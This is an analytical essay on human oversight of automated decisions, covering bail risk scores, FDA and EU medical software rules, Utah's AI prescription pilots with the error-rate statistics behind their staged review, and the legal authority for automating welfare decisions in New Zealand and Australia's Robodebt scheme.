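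The recommendation can affect judges separately from the forecast behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains that decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official tool advised it. The officials who write the table that turns scores into recommendations may therefore influence outcomes as much as the statisticians who choose the points that make up the score.

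Judges still override such tools often, and the evidence on whether they should is mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* suggests a reason. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct, while the better ones seemed to pick out more useful facts. The study covered only 62 judges, so this is suggestive at best.

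These findings may be consistent with the Dane County trial. In that trial, the judge may have resembled the better 10%, or the PSA's recommendations may have been too harsh. Either way, a general right to override can make decisions better or worse depending on who exercises it.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores, but later relied on them less. Following the scores strictly would have meant longer sentences for young defendants relative to older ones. Young people reoffend more, so their age raises their risk scores, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. Some apparently poor use of the scores may therefore reflect disagreement about the purpose of a sentence.

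### Predicting offending in the EU

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police could not, for example, use AI to list likely future burglars from their age, address and debts alone. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

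Tools that are not banned can still be high-risk. Point 6(d) of Annex III covers systems that assess a particular person's risk of offending or reoffending, for use by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples from police custody, parole, prisons and criminal courts. The filter can exempt software that only checks whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk form, but not the tool in the court example, because it profiles defendants. This part of the list does not cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen unless they identify likely offenders.

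The Commission says these tools are allowed because a detention or conviction already links the person to a crime through verifiable facts, so the prediction is not based solely on profiling. This distinction is fairly thin, because those facts concern a past offence while the score predicts a future one, and the score may rely on the kind of personal data that worried the lawmakers. One of the Commission's examples is a prison tool that uses socio-economic data. The ban therefore mostly protects people who are not yet suspects. Suspects and prisoners will have to rely on the high-risk requirements once those apply.

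A European court that adopted the PSA might avoid even those, because the Act probably doesn't cover software that only adds up points that people set in advance. A model that learned from data how to weigh the same nine factors would be high-risk.

### Why allow a score but not a draft

It seems inconsistent to bar AI from helping a judge reason about the law but let a statistical score influence whether she detains someone. In England, for example, judges may not let AI replace their own assessment of evidence, but probation officers have long used a statistical reconviction scale when preparing sentencing reports.

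One defence is that the score is a factual prediction. Researchers can check whether people who score 5 are arrested more often than people who score 2, but they cannot check a legal argument in the same way. This is a good reason to treat scores and legal arguments differently, as long as someone does the checking. It doesn't cover choosing what to predict or deciding which release conditions should follow from a score, which are value judgments. With the PSA, at least, officials make these choices openly and before the case begins, whereas nobody can say in advance which factors will most affect a chatbot's output.

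The other defence is that scores reduce human inconsistency. Two people with the same record should not get different bail because they came before different judges. Human decisions may also be simpler than they look. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modelled UK bail decisions with short decision trees that used only a few cues. If a judge already follows a crude rule without saying so, a published and tested rule would at least give the defendant something to challenge.

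However, following the PSA in every Dane County case would have been consistent but would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. A score also cannot make judges consistent if some follow it and others don't, as happened in Angelova and colleagues' study. Judges need some power to override the score when the record is wrong or the facts are unusual, so a court that adopts a score for consistency should track who overrides it, when, and with what results.

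Both defences work better for bail than for sentencing. Bail decisions largely depend on whether the defendant will return to court and avoid new offences, which is what the PSA forecasts, and the outcome is often known within months. Critics of predictive optimisation would still require the court to prove that acting on the forecast does some good. A sentence must also reflect what the offender did and how much he is to blame. Even if COMPAS correctly rated Loomis as likely to offend again, that has no bearing on how many years he deserved for fleeing a traffic officer.

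## Testing and clinician review in medicine

In medicine, testing usually comes before use, whereas Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS at sentencing before anyone had validated it on the state's own population. A company that wants to sell a tool for reading scans must first give a regulator evidence about it. Once the tool is in use, a licensed clinician still decides what to do for each patient. As evidence builds up, a regulator may let clinicians check fewer of the tool's outputs.

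Medical tools differ in how much review they get from regulators and clinicians. Some medical software in the United States reaches clinicians without any regulator having examined it, because lawmakers trusted clinicians to check its advice. A few other tools diagnose or prescribe without a clinician reviewing the case first.

### Four conditions for staying outside device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In December 2016 Congress took some decision support out of that definition, as the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm Covington lists the four conditions that software has to meet, all of them at once:

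1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern in a signal such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not primarily rely on the software when deciding about a patient.

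The head-scan tool described earlier fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how carefully the radiologist studies the images. A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third condition. Software that uses a patient's records to recommend a cancer drug to an oncologist could meet all four, and its developer could then sell it without the FDA's permission.

The fourth condition is the most relevant to human oversight. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose for a patient with kidney disease and shows the doctor the blood result and guideline it relied on. She can check both in a minute. If a learned model recommended the same dose from several hundred variables and displayed only the dose, she would have nothing to check, so the program would count as a device.

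The American exemption depends on whether the software gives the clinician a real opportunity to check its recommendations, which a developer can settle at the design stage. The AI Act instead classifies a system by its purpose, and the GDPR test depends on what the human did in the case. The American exemption gives developers a good reason to show their evidence, but it can't guarantee that clinicians review it, because the software doesn't become a medical device when a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the evidence.

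Language models make the condition harder to apply, because their explanations may have little to do with how they reached an answer. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, which a doctor can at least look up. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how AI products could meet the four conditions.

### The January 2026 revision

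The FDA published a revised interpretation of the conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington considers most of the FDA's approach unchanged.

The clearest change is for software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third condition as requiring a list of options, partly because the statute uses the plural "recommendations". Developers complained that they would have to offer several treatments even when only one was suitable. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. It has not defined how a developer should establish that only one is appropriate. It also has not changed its reading of the statute, so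 a future commissioner could start enforcing the rules again without a new law.

The revision makes less difference to urgent decisions. The FDA used to exclude software for time-critical use under the third condition and now excludes it under the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry cannot independently review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm that prompts a nurse to act within minutes is therefore still a device, although the FDA hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical".

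In 2022, the FDA based both limits on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It thought people were more likely to accept a single answer than one item on a list, and that time pressure made this worse. The 2026 revision keeps the limit on urgent use and relaxes the one on single answers. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since padding a list with unsuitable drugs is a poor way to make a doctor think. But without a list, the evidence on the screen is the main thing that might prompt her to doubt the answer. The FDA asks developers to put the details that matter for the decision first and to avoid overloading her.

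In another FDA example, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis may escape enforcement, provided that a clinician is involved and the software does not analyse the scan itself. A hospital could therefore use one AI tool that is regulated because it analyses a patient's scan and another that is unregulated in practice because it processes only the radiologist's written findings on that scan.

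Even AI tools that are regulated as medical devices do not always go through a clinical trial. For many devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without testing it on new patients.

### Two sets of EU rules for one device

EU law has no close equivalent of the American exemption. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest risk class. The Court of Justice held in 2017, under the earlier rules, that a program that checks a patient's prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses can be a device, even though it does not act directly on the patient's body. Before selling a device in class IIa or above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority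 has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the maker's quality system, technical documents and clinical evidence.

That outside check also makes AI in the device high-risk under the AI Act. The maker then has to satisfy both laws, although the same notified body can check compliance with both in one procedure. Much of the work overlaps, because each law requires the maker to manage risks, document the product and monitor it after sale. The AI Act adds more specific duties on training data, automatic logs and human oversight.

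The EU's 2026 omnibus created a way to remove the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. The European Commission is due to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by August 2027, a year before the high-risk requirements apply to medical devices. Manufacturers reasonably object to writing two risk files for one product, but the overlap in human oversight needs more care because the two laws differ. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it is less explicit than the AI Act about helping clinicians recognise automation bias or stop the system. The AI Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to competent people, which certifying the product cannot do.

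### Diagnosis without a specialist

None of these rules requires a doctor to approve every output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No specialist interprets the photographs before the patient gets the result.

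Michael Abràmoff, the system's inventor, and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre. The software found 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

It therefore missed about one in eight affected patients. That miss rate is less serious than it sounds, even with nobody checking the software, because many people with diabetes don't get an eye examination at all, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient who comes back after a year gets another chance. The software's only unsupervised decision is who needs to see a specialist. The specialist examines each referred patient and can correct a false alarm before any treatment starts.

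In 2022, ChestLink, an AI system made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received EU certification to report chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. Radiologists report the rest.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Breast screening in Sweden provides the best evidence on reducing human review without eliminating it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

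Radiologists using the AI found 338 cancers at screening, against 262 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The share of women recalled unnecessarily was almost the same, at 1.5% with the AI and 1.4% in the standard group. These early results were encouraging but incomplete, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and screening can also miss cancers that become apparent only later.

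Kristina Lång's team at Lund University therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
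| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20% more would count as no worse than the standard procedure, so the AI narrowly passed. The trial supports dropping the second reader for most women. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the first reader were dropped too. It also tested only one product in one Swedish region.

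The trial had more than 50,000 women in each group, but fewer than 100 in each had the outcome that the researchers most needed to count. Any test for rare, serious mistakes therefore needs many cases.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further by letting software renew prescriptions, a task the law reserves for licensed professionals. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the relevant regulator to suspend specific state rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the agreement in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), arguing that easier renewals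 would stop people from running out of medicine and ending up in hospital.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list has about 190 entries, including vitamin E, melatonin, antidepressants, blood thinners and diabetes treatments other than insulin.

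A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a doctor, and the patient can also ask for one. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company charges $4 for each renewal.

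Review by doctors gets lighter in three stages. Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached the pharmacy. Doctors would review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 250 prescriptions must now go through within each medication group before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

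This was a sensible correction. Under the original rule, the software could have qualified to renew blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval after 250 renewals of allergy and blood pressure drugs. Doctors would have reviewed the next 1,000 patients' renewals only after the pharmacy had received them. The drug list has nine classes, so if the groups match these classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals beforehand instead of 250. Even a class is fairly broad, though. The class for blood thinners and related drugs includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger drug that can cause serious bleeding.

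A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, including renewals that no doctor has seen. For those renewals, the name is little indication of who exercised any judgment. The office says naming a doctor keeps an accountable practitioner behind each order and leaves professional standards unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the original agreement, in which the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor whose only involvement was being the named prescriber. An injured patient can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance.

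### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that they had heard of it only once it was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or stopped needing the drug. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that a blood thinner that was safe six months ago can become dangerous if the patient gets a stomach ulcer.

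The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also offered to share data with the board and consult it on future pilots.

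While doctors still had to approve everything, suspending the pilot would have removed little risk and delayed the evidence. But the board was mostly objecting to the later stages, and the state didn't say in its answer how safe the software would have to be before doctors stopped checking its decisions in advance. The safety protocol lists measures such as the rate of agreement between doctors and the software but sets no pass marks. Associated Press reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot.

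The comparison with ordinary care also favours doctors less than the board's letter implied. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may catch an ulcer that a busy doctor would have missed, provided the patient knows about the ulcer and mentions it.

Evidence from the pilot is thin so far. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident. The company's analysis rated the possible harm from disagreements between doctors and the software as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah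 state officials added that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with one another, and that the software tended to be too cautious.

The evidence from before the launch was less relevant because it came from urgent-care consultations about new complaints, whereas the pilot concerns long-term medicines. Doctronic had compared its software with doctors in 500 of these consultations and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first.

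The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the medical board in June to support stronger safeguards and physician oversight. In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected that to end soon. The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in a headache remedy. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision from the office.

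The FDA has not intervened in the pilot, which it told Politico was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic regards its software as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. But software that talks to patients and sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy isn't advising a health professional, so it doesn't seem to meet all four conditions for the exemption. Covington lists AI-generated renewals among the products that the FDA has yet to address.

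### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals in one medication group and find no serious error. That doesn't mean the software makes none. If *p* is the true rate of serious errors, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If doctors find no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 12 in every 1,000 renewals would contain a serious error, and a sample of 250 would still contain none about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If doctors find one serious error in the first 250, the limit rises to about 1.9%.

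The true rate may well be far lower than 1.2%. A rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for an allergy spray, but it plainly would not be for a blood thinner. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but 250 cases are far too few to support that claim.

If the 1,000 cases in the second stage are also clean, the limit for all 1,250 falls to 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. This calculation assumes that the software stays the same, but Doctronic plans to keep improving its system using results from the pilot. A major update could leave the office with evidence about a version that nobody uses any more.

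It also assumes that the reviewing doctor recognises every serious error. She sees what the patient told the chatbot. If the patient forgot to mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the software may recommend a renewal that could kill the patient, and the doctor may approve it. High agreement is useful evidence that the software does what doctors would do with the same information, but it doesn't measure safety. To measure safety, the state would need to follow patients afterwards, as the Swedish researchers did, and ideally compare them with people who renewed in the ordinary way.

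The last stage is good at detecting common problems but can take many months to detect rare ones. If one of 1,000 renewals each month contained a serious error, doctors who reviewed a random 10% would take ten months on average to come across the first case, and those who reviewed 5% would take 20. Complaints and reports from pharmacists might well reveal the problem sooner. But the office says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so they may have no extra time to look for errors.

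### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots and agreements with two large health systems for future projects, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions. Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health will diagnose acne and prescribe drugs for it. This is the largest step of the three because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug.

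Nolla's users photograph their faces and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends a prescription. It may not prescribe pills or treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These limits follow the office's principle that it is less willing to test a use when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo, which makes a first prescription for an acne cream easier to justify than a tenth renewal of a blood thinner.

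The table compares Nolla's stages with those for Doctronic and Legion Health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved Legion Health's psychiatric renewals after Doctronic's pilot. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for a first stage with no serious errors.

| Pilot | Reviewed before the pharmacy gets it | Reviewed afterwards | Long-term sample | Rate still possible after a clean first stage |
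|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals | First 250 in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | 1.2% in each group |
| Legion: psychiatric renewals | First 250, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Random monthly sample | 1.2% |
| Nolla: acne | First 100 patients | Next 400, weekly | At least 10% a month | 3% |

In the first stage of pilots like Nolla's, two doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the software needs at least 95% agreement with them and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If those cases were realistic and someone knew the right answers, they would provide better evidence about rare errors than the first 100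 patients can, although tests on images don't capture the risk that a patient forgets to mention a pregnancy.

The medical board's protest seems to have changed how Utah approves pilots. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews. This is better than letting the company choose the doctor, because the company earns more when its reviewers agree with the software. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October launch also brought in outside evaluators.

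Perhaps the best safeguard in the newer pilots is that doctors go back to approving every prescription once a company reports a severe injury or critical failure, which it must do within 24 hours. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still doubts that AI working alone can meet the standards expected of doctors. If he is right, this automatic return to full review will matter more than the conditions for relaxing it.

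### Staged release in courts and benefit agencies

A benefit agency could copy much of this. It has far more cases than Utah's pilots, and a large agency might review 3,000 decisions in a few days. Officials could start by approving every award the software calculates, then check awards afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Instead of medication groups, the agency could use groups of claimants, such as employees on fixed pay, the self-employed and people with irregular hours. It could assess the software separately for each group, so that good results in thousands of easy cases wouldn't lead to less review of the hard ones.

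The reviewing official would also need better information than the software has. If the tax record is wrong, an official who looks at the same record will confirm the wrong award. For at least part of the sample, she should phone the claimant or ask the employer. These checks make each review more expensive, but without them the agency would again be measuring how often the official agrees with the software.

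Two features of the Utah pilots don't transfer easily to welfare agencies. First, patients choose to use the chatbot and can see a doctor elsewhere, but a claimant cannot take her application to another agency. The agency could partly compensate by passing every refusal to an official, much as Doctronic's software passes on doubtful renewals. Second, a regulator separate from the company decides whether the company may advance. An agency that tests its own software, and has already counted the staff savings in its budget, has a strong reason to find that the software passed. Someone outside the agency should set the pass marks before the first case.

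Courts could use staged release for tasks whose answers staff can check. If software removes names from family judgments, staff could review every page at first and count the names it missed. Three thousand judgments with no missed name would be reasonable evidence for checking fewer, but a court might still want a person to read each one because a single mistake could harm a child.

A court, by contrast, has no later scan to compare with the judgment, so it could only measure how often judges agree with the software. In Utah, doctors agreed with the software about as often as with one another, which is informative because doctors following the same guidelines should mostly agree. Judges with wide discretion often disagree, so software could agree with them as often as they agree with one another and still decide many cases badly. A court that hears 200 contested custody cases a year would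 also need 15 years to collect 3,000, and by then the law, the families and the software would all have changed.

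## Authority to automate cash benefits and to flag claims

A benefit agency that wanted to copy Utah by releasing its software in stages would first need legal authority to let software make decisions. When a statute gives an official the power to grant or refuse a benefit, the official can't hand that power to a machine without legal permission. Welfare legislation therefore usually specifies which decisions a computer may make, and often excludes those that require discretion. Software that only picks out claims for an official to examine seldom needs this permission, because the official still makes the decision. However, being picked may itself harm the claimant.

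### Laws that let a computer decide

Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion and no room for judgment. The country's social security code is less strict about benefits, allowing automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

British law is broader. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make any of the minister's decisions under the main benefit laws, as long as an official is responsible for operating the computer. It has no exception for discretionary decisions, so any limit must come from the general law on public decisions. According to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, too little human oversight of such a system may amount to an unlawful fettering of discretion, which means following a fixed rule when the law requires a decision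 on the individual case. A claimant can make that argument only if she finds out that software decided her case.

Social Security Scotland told claimants in *Automated decision making*, a page archived in 2023, that it automated only decisions in their favour, such as some awards of the Scottish Child Payment. An official therefore handled every refusal. This rule is attractive because a mistaken refusal can leave a family without food, which is worse than a mistaken award that costs the state some money. Its weakness is that an award can look favourable but be too low.

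### New Zealand's general power

New Zealand used to have a narrow list of welfare tasks that could be automated. In 2023 its Ministry of Social Development gained clear authority to automate the treatment of some child support payments, such as matching them to claimants and counting them as income (New Zealand Gazette, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018*, 2023). Ministers later agreed to add a few more tasks.

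In practice the Ministry of Social Development had gone much further. It told ministers in a briefing that it used automated decisions in 33 processes (Ministry of Social Development, 2025), but in October 2025 its website listed only two. In its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), the ministry acknowledges that some of its automated processes contained discretionary decisions. It removed its legal advice from the published version, so the public can't see how serious it thought the legal problem was.

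More than 900,000 people receive the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs. The ministry estimated that going back to granting it by hand would occupy about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. Those staff would probably add little, since the payment goes to people who already receive a qualifying benefit or pension.

New Zealand's Parliament passed the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* (2026) under urgency in late May. There was no select committee stage and there were no public submissions, as CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) complains. The Act received royal assent on 5 June, and most of it came into force on 1 July.

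According to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, the ministry may approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" or carry out any duty under the provisions the law covers. The bill repealed the list that had limited what could be automated. It also extended the power to approve automated systems to assistance programmes that the ministry runs without specific legislation.

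In return, the bill strengthened the rules on the ministry's own standard for automated decisions. The standard must now cover accuracy, bias, transparency, human oversight and several other topics, though the bill leaves the content to the ministry. The ministry must consult the Human Rights Commission as well as the Privacy Commissioner about any change.

### Whether automation stops at straightforward decisions

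In a statement from the New Zealand Government (2026), Louise Upston, the social development minister, said that the ministry would automate only decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion". The Green Party's spokesman, Menéndez March (2026), said in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* that the bill allowed automation for "any and all decisions on benefits".

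The Greens' reading of the law is more accurate. The general power has no exception for discretionary decisions, and the ministry's standard provides a procedure for automating them. Under the version in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), staff must identify any legal risk. They must then remove or reduce it, or the "business owner", the person accountable for the process, must accept it. The standard also allows for rules that a machine-learning system derived from data, though the minister stresses that none of this is generative AI.

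Upston was describing how the government intends to use the power, and the ministry's first uses are fairly simple. But a later minister could use it differently without returning to Parliament. CCS Disability Action objects that the ministry decides what counts as straightforward and can change its own standard. The duty to consult the watchdogs gives some protection, but they have no veto. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) acknowledges that the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. The ministry went ahead because it thought the safeguards were enough.

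Parliament also passed the welfare bill at an odd time, about five weeks after the justice minister asked New Zealand's Law Commission to review automated decisions across government. When it received that request in April, the Law Commission (2026) noted that the country had no overarching law or guidance on the subject.

A broad power is defensible because a list in a statute goes out of date. An agency with 33 automated processes and authority for only a few of them must either stop the others or continue them with doubtful authority. But Parliament could have let the ministry choose which processes to automate while excluding discretionary decisions. That limit would not have prevented anything the minister said she intended to do.

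### Silence and suspension

Parliament can also make a decision straightforward by removing discretion. New Zealand now requires the ministry to review many benefits at least once a year. Under the Act, the ministry "must suspend" the benefit of a claimant who doesn't answer the review questions by the deadline. A program can apply that rule because it only has to check whether an answer arrived.

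The table shows how the ministry divides the work between software and staff.

| Situation | Who acts first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant confirms that nothing has changed | Software | Payment continues |
| Claimant reports a change | Staff | They reassess the benefit |
| Declared income has not changed for three years | Staff | They consider asking for more information |
| Claimant does not answer by the deadline | Software | It suspends payment |
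| A dependent child turns 18 and the caregiver does not answer | Software | It removes the child from the caregiver's benefit |
| Claimant challenges an automated decision | Staff | A person reviews it |

The first uses under the new rules, from 1 July, included the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit, according to a notice in the New Zealand Gazette. These benefits go to people who care for children whose parents can't.

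The law thus requires staff to consider the case before the ministry continues some payments that might be too high, but the ministry describes no similar check before software stops payments to someone who hasn't replied to a letter. This is nearly the reverse of the Scottish rule. A claimant who has just left a violent partner may never see the letter, and the software can't distinguish her from someone who ignored it because they had found a job.

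The claimant does get some protection. The ministry normally has to give her at least 20 working days' notice, and it can extend the deadline for a good reason if she asks before the deadline passes. After a suspension, she usually has eight weeks to respond before the ministry cancels the benefit. In *Modernising our processes* (2026), Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises to tell claimants when it has automated a decision and to have a person carry out any review. A phone call before the suspension would probably be more useful to someone who never opened the first letter.

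The ministry expects the changes, together with an earlier law on annual reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years. CCS Disability Action argues that a system designed to pay out less will inevitably affect who gets paid. This criticism is partly unfair, because some of the savings should come from people who were no longer entitled. But the total doesn't separate those savings from money withheld from entitled people who failed to answer. The ministry could find out how much came from each group by contacting a random sample of suspended claimants and checking whether they still qualified.

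### How Robodebt invented debts

Both sides of the New Zealand debate had Australia in mind. Its Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when software correctly follows wrong instructions.

Australian unemployment benefit depended on what a claimant earned each fortnight. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a year. Robodebt's software compared those figures with what the claimant had reported. If they differed, the agency asked her to explain, usually online. If she didn't respond or couldn't produce her old payslips, the software divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as her income for each one.

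Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives A$600 in benefits in each of the year's other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified income test, a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

*supposed overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425*

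| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She reported everything honestly and received what she was due, but the averaged figures show her working while she was unemployed. Averaging is accurate for people with a steady wage, but it is least reliable for casual and seasonal workers, who are also likely to move on and off benefits.

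The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. A government normally has to prove that someone owes it money. Before Robodebt, officials had often investigated mismatches themselves, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old from a business that no longer existed.

In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 had for years let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, but Robodebt's method of calculating debts had no legal basis. Entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, and an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government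 conceded that it could not lawfully claim a debt on the basis of such an average.

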